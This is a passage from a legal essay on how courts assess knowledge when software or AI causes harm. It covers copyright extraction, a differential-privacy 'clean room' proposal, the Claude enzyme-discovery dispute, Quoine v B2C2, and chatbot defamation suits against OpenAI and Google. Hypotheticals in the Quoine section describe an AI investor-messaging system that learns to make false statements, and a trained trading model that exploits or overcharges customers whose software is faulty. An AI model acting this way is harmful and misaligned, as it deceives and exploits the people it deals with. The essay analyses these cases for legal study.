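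Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. This test would fit both European results. It would also mean that Llama 3.1 70B is probably a copy of *Harry Potter* but probably not of *Sandman Slim*, and that lawyers would have to test a model book by book. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely outcome under current law.

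### A user who never saw the original

Suppose a baker asks a chatbot for a short rhyme about baking cookies in December. The chatbot returns eight lines of a children's song that is still in copyright. The baker has never heard the song and prints the lines on paper bags.

The song's owner still has to show access to the song, and its being online is weak evidence of that. A better argument is that the developer had access and the baker copied the song through the model. Someone who photocopies a poem from a magazine has copied the poet's work, even if the magazine printed it without permission. The judge in Harrison's case also thought it made no difference if another musician had supplied some of the notes. So under American law the baker probably infringes, although the baker's innocence could reduce the damages.

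Some scholars think this is wrong and cite a 1995 case in which a court refused to hold an internet provider directly liable for copies its machines made automatically. The court said direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation." This could help the baker with the copy that appeared on the screen, but it helps less with the bags, since printing them was deliberate.

The Munich court blamed the developer. It held that OpenAI, and not its users, was responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because the users' prompts had been simple. That seems right for the baker's request, which contained none of the song, but the argument would be weaker if the baker had pasted in the first verse and asked for the second. (Whether a developer is also liable for contributing to a user's infringement depends on separate rules, which were at issue in *Cox v. Sony*.)

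In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) tries to make this distinction mathematically precise. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, accepts that users may well be liable under strict liability, but starts from the idea that this is sometimes unjust. Users have no practical way to check whether an output copies something. Cohen calls a model "tainted" if it enables users who know nothing about the training data to reproduce training works word for word. Such users can't be at fault for the copying, because the expression can only have come through the model.

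An earlier definition, "near access-freeness", which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023, fails to rule out tainted models. It compares the real model with a "safe" model whose developer never used the work in question. For any prompt, the real model may be at most 2^*k* times as likely as the safe one to produce something substantially similar to the work. If *k* is 10, the factor is about a thousand, so an output that has a one in a trillion trillion chance of coming from the safe model is still very unlikely to come from the real one. But the limit applies to each prompt separately. Cohen constructs a model that satisfies it and still reveals *k* bits of the training data with every prompt, so with *k* at 10, a user could extract a 4,000-bit lyric with a fixed series of 400 prompts. In another construction, the model outputs a work's whole text in response to a single prompt that states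 only the work's unprotected ideas.

Cohen's replacement borrows from the software industry's "clean room" practice. To imitate a competitor's program lawfully, a company has engineers who have never seen the original code write a new program from a description of what the original does. Cohen applies this to AI by imagining the model that the developer would have got if the training data had not included the work in question or anything derived from it.

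A user counts as blameless if they would be unlikely to copy the work in the clean room, where the model has never encountered it. The baker is blameless because such a model would almost never write the song. Someone who pastes in most of the song and asks for light edits is not blameless, because they would copy it in the clean room too. The guarantee is that if a user's probability of copying in the clean room is at most β, their probability of copying with the real model is at most κ. A user who wants a smaller κ has to behave more carefully, which means a smaller β.

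Developers can provide this guarantee by training with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no single item has much influence on the model. In its simplest form, adding or removing one item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20, so a baker with a one-in-a-billion chance of reproducing a particular song in the clean room would have a chance of at most about 20 in a billion with the real model. The risks for different songs add up, but each one is very small.

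This protection covers only one item, but a popular song appears in many. With ten copies in the training data, the factor becomes e^30, or about ten trillion, which makes the guarantee worthless. The guarantee therefore requires what Cohen calls a "golden" dataset, in which, roughly, no more than one item comes from any given copyrighted work. Besides removing exact duplicates, the developer has to find translations, parodies, cover versions and long quotations, and decide which of them would legally count as derived from the original.

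Critics say this is unrealistic for the enormous datasets behind large models. Cohen agrees that the concern is justified but suggests that the approach may be practical in some settings. For the copying that still occurs, the paper proposes an indemnification policy to assign blame. I expect a policy like this to matter more in practice than the theorem, because ordinary users can understand a promise to pay legal costs.

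### The enzyme system that Claude found

The baker's song was in the training data, but in September 2026 a dispute arose over whether a model had used unpublished research that scientists had shown it only in conversation.

On September 23 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude models had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

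One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. An agent noticed a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters, beside the gene for a known enzyme. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that became a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Its function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

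Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that he also told the Times he had come across the enzymes in 2022, and that the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. He said the team hadn't published any of this, but regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts.

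Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October. Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", but, according to Recul, he didn't accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately and said he couldn't prove that it had been used. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. In a later interview with a Turkish news agency, which Sabah published as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that Claude had also had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages.

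Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team couldn't see those transcripts. Mestre's work was unpublished, so only the last two points answer him, and only if they are accurate and cover everything he shared. A file that Claude opened through a connection to Google Drive might not count as part of a "transcript".

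### What would settle it

Mestre's work could have reached the search in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible route | What would check it | What Anthropic has said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the team's chats or files | A search of the training data for the team's drafts, gene lists and the word "jumbotrons" | It didn't train Claude on user transcripts |
| Agents opening the team's files during the search | Complete logs of the files and websites the agents opened | Its session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly |
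| Anthropic's scientists knowing of the work | The exact prompt, the scientists' notes and records of who opened user data | Its biology team has no access to user transcripts |

The evidence about the transcripts comes from Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. They also trace the discovery to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that an agent could notice the repeats unaided, but it can't rule out that training made the agent more likely to look in the right place. Michael Bolton's tape of his songwriting session likewise couldn't rule out an earlier influence.

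Investigators could go further by repeating the search, which no court could have done with Harrison. They could give the same prompt and DNA data to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats, and run it many times. If that model often found ART, the team's work wasn't necessary for the discovery. If it didn't, the older model might simply be less capable. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included the team's material, but training a leading model twice is very expensive.

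Even a successful rerun would show only that Claude could have found ART without the team's work, not that it did. Copyright lawyers have made a similar objection to near access-freeness, because someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they could have got it elsewhere. Searching the training data is therefore the more direct test, as long as the search covers paraphrases and data as well as exact sentences.

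The resemblance between the two findings is also weaker evidence of copying than a resemblance between two songs. Mestre emphasizes that both findings involve the same genes in the same viruses, but anyone who finds this system will find those genes. Harrison could have chosen other notes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Shared mistakes or arbitrary choices, such as the same wrong boundary for a gene, would be stronger evidence. On the public evidence, independent discovery seems more likely than use of the team's files, but Anthropic holds nearly all the records that could show otherwise.

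Copyright would be little help to Mestre, because it protects the wording of a draft, not the facts in it. A trade secret claim might fit better, if the team had kept the finding secret enough to qualify. Under the American federal statute, such a claim generally requires that whoever used the secret knew, or had reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means or came from someone with a duty to protect it. A company that hasn't noticed a trace of the secret in its model's parameters might not meet that standard. Mestre's public complaint gave Anthropic a reason to check, but he says he can't prove his suspicion, so the complaint may not be enough to give Anthropic reason to know.

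## A trading program and its programmer's knowledge: Quoine v B2C2

Around midnight on April 19, 2017, trading software made thirteen contracts at about 250 times the market price with no one monitoring it. Singapore's courts had to decide whether the company that profited had known that the other side was making a mistake. The courts could ask the programmer why he had written the relevant behavior into the program, which isn't possible when investigating what a language model has learned.

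### Thirteen trades overnight

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98 percent of the market-making, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine's Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and posted orders based on them.

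B2C2, an English company, was a much smaller market-maker there. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software. The software read the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignored any that were too small, and calculated a price, which it adjusted in further steps. Without enough orders, it would have had no starting point and would have stopped working. Boonen therefore made it always add an imaginary order at a fixed fallback price, which the judges call a "deep price". For sales of ether, he first set this price at "a very high number" of bitcoin per ether, then 50, and finally 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

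The trades came about as follows:

1. On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down until hardly any were left.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software checked whether they could repay by simulating trades at the prices then on offer. With so few offers left, the simulation showed both accounts falling short.
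4. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, working its way up through more and more expensive offers.
5. B2C2's software had meanwhile fallen back on Boonen's price and was offering ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. Once these were the cheapest offers left, the exchange accepted them.

B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. The two customers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. The next morning Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made a filled order "irreversible".

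### Why knowledge mattered

Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that it hadn't given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the agreement. Its main remaining defense was unilateral mistake, in which only one party to a contract is mistaken.

Contract law generally holds people to what they appear to have agreed, because otherwise anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming a private misunderstanding. That reason doesn't apply if the other side knew about the mistake, so the defense depends on knowledge. Singapore has two versions of it. At common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew, and willful blindness counts as actual knowledge. In equity, a body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, a court can set the contract aside if the other side had at least constructive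 knowledge and also acted unconscionably.

At common law the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. The judges cited an English case in which a company settled a shipping claim after its employee used the wrong date for when a ship had finished unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date wasn't one of its terms. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought Pulsar and Tomita had made a similar mistake in assuming that the exchange would work properly. The orders placed for them were to buy at the best available price, and the software carried out those orders.

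This was enough to defeat the common-law defense. But the judges left open whether equity also requires a mistake about a term, so they still had to consider what B2C2 knew.

### Looking to the programmer

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, had to decide whose state of mind counted. He contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, where the intention of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on explains what the machine does. The person who switches on trading software may have no idea why it behaves as it does, so he looked to the programmer's state of mind when the software was written.

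Four of the five appeal judges agreed. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so they reasoned that one could work backward from the output to its programmer's state of mind. They attributed Boonen's knowledge to B2C2.

Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had objected to Thorley's ruling, arguing that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. It added that the relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed, and that the knowledge of anyone running the program counts as well as the programmer's. Someone who notices a fault and leaves the software on to profit from it therefore can't plead ignorance.

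Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) criticizes the majority for the "apparently nonsensical conclusion" that the contracts were made when the programs were set in motion. This seems to be a misreading. The majority said that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, and looked back to the programming only to determine what B2C2 knew.

The test was whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. The majority answered no. Boonen wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price unlikely and hadn't considered customers who traded with borrowed money. He changed B2C2's code on April 13, the day of Quoine's error, but Thorley accepted that this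 was a coincidence. Thorley had also called the fallback price opportunistic but not "sinister". The email came after the contracts, so it fell outside the relevant period, and someone who had planned to exploit a mistake would have been unlikely to react that way.

The finding that Boonen lacked actual knowledge is well supported, but the finding that he lacked constructive knowledge is harder to defend. The judges said that programmers don't have to foresee the details, but then wrote that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the failure of the Quoter Program to the trades themselves. On their own test, they should have asked whether a reasonable programmer would have realized that nobody pays such a price on purpose. Boonen's explanation was that very unusual market conditions might justify it, although none ever had. Thorley found the question of Boonen's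 knowledge the "most troubling" part of the case.

The word "only" also makes the test very hard to meet. A programmer who expected nine out of ten acceptances to be mistakes would not have the required knowledge. One who never thought about it might also escape a finding of knowledge, while a more careful colleague who worked out how the fallback price could be triggered might not. Constructive knowledge is supposed to remove the advantage of not thinking about the risk, which is another reason to apply it strictly.

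Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, but B2C2 didn't get the bitcoin itself. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand it over because its price had risen so much by 2019 that this would have caused substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages to be decided later.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have set the trades aside. He agreed that the common-law defense failed, but thought the court could undo the trades in equity if an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

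This made the email central. Boonen had testified that when he saw the trades, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance doubted that Boonen could have believed this for more than a second, since B2C2's connections to fifteen exchanges would have shown him otherwise. B2C2 had recognized the error as soon as a person looked at the trades.

Quoine had proposed a similar test, which imagined the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to let software trade for them and hadn't agreed to a final check before each trade. Mance replied that contract law regularly asks what reasonable people would have understood, and that it was more artificial to judge a trade by what someone thought long before it. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and traders who use them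 don't accept every consequence of a breakdown. He also asked what should happen if a mouse had eaten the cable to the Quoter Program, in which case nobody would be at fault but the trades would be just as absurd.

Under Mance's rule, a court could still refuse to intervene if B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. Mance also weighed Quoine's carelessness against it, but did not think it enough to justify B2C2's windfall, which he put at perhaps millions of dollars.

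Mance has the better argument about fairness, because B2C2 stood to lose only money it had never expected to make. He is less convincing when he compares his test to the law on dishonesty. In a dishonesty case, a court first establishes what the person actually knew and then judges their conduct by an objective standard. Under Mance's test, the court assumes knowledge that nobody at B2C2 had until morning. Assuming that knowledge is acceptable for reversing a trade, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

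### Programs that learn

The majority described a deterministic program both as one that always gives the same output for the same input and as one that does only what its programmer told it to do, but a program can have either property without the other. A trained neural network with fixed parameters and no randomness can have the first even though nobody chose its outputs. A handwritten program that picks at random from three prices isn't deterministic, but its programmer knows exactly what it might do. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the number 10.

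The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, gives this difference more weight. It contrasts older systems, whose developers supplied the rules, with machine learning systems, which learn from data.

Suppose B2C2 had trained a model on thousands of simulated trading days, rewarding it for profits. On a few of those days the orders ran out, and an offer to sell ether for ten bitcoin happened to succeed. The model learned to make such offers whenever orders were scarce. Nobody at B2C2 chose the price or wrote a rule for an empty market, but the model still made the same thirteen trades on April 19.

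The majority started by asking why someone had programmed the software to produce a particular output. Nobody programmed the trained model to produce its output. Its developers chose the reward and the simulations, and may never have imagined the strategy that resulted. If the inquiry ended there, B2C2's legal position would be stronger the less its staff understood the model.

The rule about later knowledge is more useful. If an engineer read a test report showing that the model made its largest profits from buyers whose software had failed, and left the model running, B2C2 would have known about the relevant type of mistake before the contracts were formed. If the report existed but nobody read it, the case would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have read it. Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence, where a computer might be said "to have a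 mind of its own".

Mance's test gives the same answer for the learned model as for Boonen's program, because it starts from the trades. But it works only when the error is obvious. A model might learn to recognize customers with faulty software and charge them 3 percent too much. A trader looking at those prices would see nothing odd, so someone would have to investigate what the model was responding to.

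In an example the Law Commission gives from criminal law, a company lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages, and the system learns that false statements persuade more people to invest. English law makes it a crime to induce certain financial agreements by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. Knowledge here means the relevant person's knowledge, not the AI system's, and no employee knew that the system was making false statements. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and unreasonably took that risk.

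The paper suggests that a company's awareness of the risk and the unreasonableness of taking it could both be difficult to prove. Awareness should be easier, because AI systems "routinely" produce false information, according to the paper, and few companies could credibly claim not to have known of the risk. Whether taking it was unreasonable would depend more on how the company had tested the system. If neither knowledge nor recklessness can be proved, there is no crime. The commission doesn't assume this is always wrong, since the law already leaves some harms without anyone liable for them.

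### Extending the ruling

English law reformers have considered the questions raised in *Quoine* but haven't settled them for trained models. In 2021 the Law Commission advised the government that existing law can support contracts that programs carry out automatically (*Smart contracts*). According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, the Commission said the doctrine of unilateral mistake might need adapting when computers agree contracts autonomously. It recommended that courts clarify whose knowledge matters, what type of knowledge is required, and over what period. But it assumed that a program acts only on its programmer's instructions, which isn't true of a trained model. The 2025 discussion paper makes no proposals for reform.

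In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on liability for harms caused by AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded that established law can largely deal with these harms. The taskforce defines AI by its autonomy, so its statement covers the kind of system that the court in *Quoine* did not address. But the statement focuses on torts, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, while *Quoine* was about whether contracts were binding.

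The section on deceit in the taskforce's statement is the most relevant to what B2C2 knew. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce suggests that a person is liable for a false statement generated by AI only if they knew enough about the statement's "parameters" and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. If "parameters" means the range of statements the system might produce, a company could know enough without having written or read the false statement. It could gain that knowledge by testing a learned model, even though no programmer had specified the model's outputs.

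## False statements by a chatbot: Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, but nobody at the company knew that the chatbot had made up an embezzlement case against the radio host Mark Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled that this general knowledge wasn't enough and ended Walters's suit for defamation (harming someone's reputation with a false statement) before it reached a jury. Like the judges in *Quoine*, she had to decide how specific a company's knowledge of a mistake must be.

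### An invented lawsuit

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated shows about gun rights. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of it. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun news site, sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. He had already seen the press release about the suit when he asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the conversation in detail.

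Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted in a link instead, but ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet or read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled from the foundation. On the third try, ChatGPT named Walters as the treasurer, a job he had never held. It eventually produced a whole complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder accused Walters of manipulating bank statements to hide the theft. Its case number belonged to an unrelated case.

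A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Riehl had agreed to terms of use with a similar warning, and he had seen "flat-out fictional" answers before. The model's training data ended in 2021, two years before the foundation sued, although ChatGPT's output included this information only after the accusation against Walters.

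The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed, and each quoted his deposition. OpenAI emphasized that he had known immediately that the summary didn't match the complaint. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted him as finding the text "very convincing" and saying, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." Riehl could have known that ChatGPT was describing the wrong lawsuit and still wondered whether it had turned up a real one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had testified to suspecting this at one point, but argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. Riehl searched online, asked his business partner, and then called the founder, Alan Gottlieb, who told him that none of it had happened. The checking took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the story.

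### Two levels of fault

What a person must prove about the publisher's state of mind depends on who is suing. According to the Dallas Bar Association (2026), a private person usually needs to show only negligence, which here means less care than a reasonable publisher would take. A public official or public figure has to show "actual malice". Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, this means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it doesn't require ill will. The evidence of actual malice must also be "clear and convincing", which is a higher standard than civil cases normally require.

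"Reckless" has a stricter meaning here than in the *Model Penal Code*, since knowingly running a substantial risk of error isn't enough. A reckless publisher must have seriously doubted the statement or been aware that it was probably false. An editor who thinks a story has a one in five chance of being wrong and prints it anyway may be careless, but probably isn't acting with actual malice. An editor who should have had doubts but didn't isn't acting with actual malice either.

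### The grounds for the ruling

Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. She first held that the text had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as stating "actual facts". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she relied on the disclaimers, on ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link, and on Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false.

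This is the weakest part of the decision. At that stage a judge is supposed to view disputed facts in favor of the side resisting dismissal, and Riehl had testified that he suspected his friend. The disclaimers are also a doubtful basis for a general rule. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, suits like this one will fail. Goldman also thought the case was terrible, and a poor guide to how courts will decide stronger ones.

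The second ground was fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would invent facts. Cason answered that this theory would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability. She also noted that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters didn't rebut that testimony.

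Cason was right that a company isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. By that standard, every newspaper would be negligent. But a company can lead its industry without taking reasonable care, and Goldman observes that one as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet. Walters might have done better with the narrower claim that a careful developer would have stopped ChatGPT from summarizing a link when it had just replied that it couldn't open links. He would have needed an expert to say that this was feasible.

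Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so proving negligence wouldn't have been enough anyway. Walters objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT made up the accusation.

The last ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the output hadn't harmed him, and he hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

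### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

On actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI was about as aware as a defendant could be that it was publishing falsehoods. He cited its constant warnings to users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." Walters compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it.

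Cason wasn't persuaded. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her finding that there was no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. The company had to be aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, not just that ChatGPT might make a mistake.

The arithmetic supports her. If a chatbot gets one factual statement in twenty wrong, someone who knows only this should think that any given statement is 95 percent likely to be true, and so should not think it is probably false. Altman's remark was presumably a joke, or at least not an estimate that most answers were wrong.

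But error rates vary with the request. If a model nearly always invents a summary when it can't open a link, an engineer who knows this also knows, without reading the next such summary, that it will probably be false. The majority in *Quoine* accepted knowledge of this kind when it said that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake. Cason's phrase "any way of knowing" seems to allow the same argument, although her emphasis on the specific output could count against it. Walters instead relied on ChatGPT's general tendency to invent things and offered no evidence that OpenAI's staff knew how it handled links.

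The other difficulty was whose knowledge counts. Under *Sullivan*, the state of mind has to be "brought home" to the people in the organization who were responsible for the publication. OpenAI argued that nobody there had even been aware of the output before Riehl saw it. Walters replied that *Sullivan* was about a newspaper advertisement, which people had handled before it was printed. On OpenAI's reasoning, he said, a company could escape liability for any falsehood by building a machine that published without human involvement. (He didn't argue that ChatGPT itself knew the story was false, which would depend partly on whether models represent falsehood internally.)

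Cason looked for someone at OpenAI who knew the statement was false and found no one. This follows the existing rule, which exists to protect publishers that honestly don't know a statement is false. But it leaves public figures with little protection, since a chatbot could repeat the same falsehood about one of them for years as long as nobody at the company found out. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge companies by the care they take would avoid this problem. Under the existing rule, the obvious remedy is to tell the company, but Walters didn't do so before he sued.

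### When the company has been told

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, says he repeatedly told Google that its AI was making false statements about him. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), recounts his allegations, which no court has yet tested. He alleges that in December 2023 he found Google's chatbot Bard falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and an employee contacted him. Two months later she wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further complaints from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

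Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced after that, between August 14 and October 17. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four of them, all produced within two weeks, placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol.

Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit, relying heavily on *Walters*. She refused on July 24, 2026, so Starbuck can now seek evidence from Google. Adams noted that Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas a Delaware complaint survives a motion to dismiss if the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck also alleged, as Walters could not, that Google had known about the problem before publishing the statements and had done nothing about it. And Delaware law doesn't require Starbuck to show that readers believed the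 statements.

The decision doesn't establish that Google knew anything. Neither side gave Adams the 2025 complaints, so she could say only that they might have listed the same falsehoods and might have reached the people responsible for the AI's output. Google argued that notice to its lawyers wasn't notice to those people. Adams wasn't convinced that the legal department fell outside that group, because she considered managing an AI tool "certainly a team effort", but she left the question for later.

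Much will depend on what the complaints covered. If they mentioned the riot, Google had specific notice of a claim that its AI then produced four times. The complaints could hardly have given notice of a shooting that the AI hadn't yet made up. For the shooting claim, Starbuck would need to argue that Google knew its tools usually made up the crimes they attributed to him, so the next one would probably be false too. Walters could have made the same kind of argument about links.

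Starbuck also relies on the AI's statements that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage him and that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams declined to disregard these statements before seeing any evidence. They are close to worthless as evidence, because the AI could have invented them, as it invented a shooting. Google's records should show whether either claim is true.

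Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot had also said he was at the riot, according to Claims Journal (2026). *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, suffered a loss and had readers who believed the falsehood. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales, though no such suit existed. The complaint alleges that the AI summary above Google's search results cited sources that didn't support the claim, as Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*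 describes.

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, so Google has known about the accusation since at least then. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure, it will need to prove only negligence, and ignoring a detailed complaint is good evidence of negligence. Google moved the case to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. That request was still pending when Lambert reviewed the case in *Defamation in the AI Age*.

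A German court has already ruled against Google in a case where the company had been warned about its AI's statements. Google's AI summaries had linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. The companies sent a formal legal warning, but a search on February 10, 2026, still returned much the same text, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Google said it would appeal.

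### Blocking a known falsehood

Section 230, a federal statute, usually protects American websites from liability for what their users post, even after they receive a complaint. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot writes its own sentences.

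Without that protection, notice could solve both of Walters's problems. Once a company receives a letter identifying a false claim, with proof, a specific person there knows that specific claim is false. If the chatbot keeps repeating it and nobody tries to stop it, the company is much like a newspaper that reprints a story after learning it is wrong. Honest mistakes would still be protected, and developers would have to deal only with falsehoods that someone has pointed out.

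The main objection is that a developer can't delete a falsehood from a model as an editor can delete a sentence, because in many cases there is no stored sentence. ChatGPT apparently made up the story about Walters as it answered, and when he and Riehl entered the same prompts the next day, they couldn't reproduce it. OpenAI's expert testified that preventing every such error is "nearly impossible" and that the company can't check the accuracy of answers as the model generates them.

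That testimony was about errors in general, though. To block one known falsehood, a developer only has to recognize it, not determine whether every answer is true. A second program could read any answer that mentions Walters and stop those that accuse him of embezzling. It would miss some accusations, such as those that describe him without using his name. It might also block accurate answers, including any explanation of *Walters v. OpenAI*, which has to mention the accusation. And some people who complain will be lying about accusations that are true, so a denial alone doesn't give a company knowledge that the accusation is false.

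It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If a chatbot repeats a claim once in every thousand answers about someone, a hundred test questions have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. With millions of users, the claim would keep appearing.

These difficulties are a good reason not to make companies guarantee that a falsehood will never reappear, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that does nothing, because actual malice depends on what its people knew and did. A sincere attempt to prevent a repeat is evidence against actual malice even if it fails. Walters complained that OpenAI wouldn't say whether it had made any such attempt. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, though Google is in a much better position to know. Adams found no authority requiring that explanation at this stage.

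## Knowing that customers break the law: Cox v. Sony

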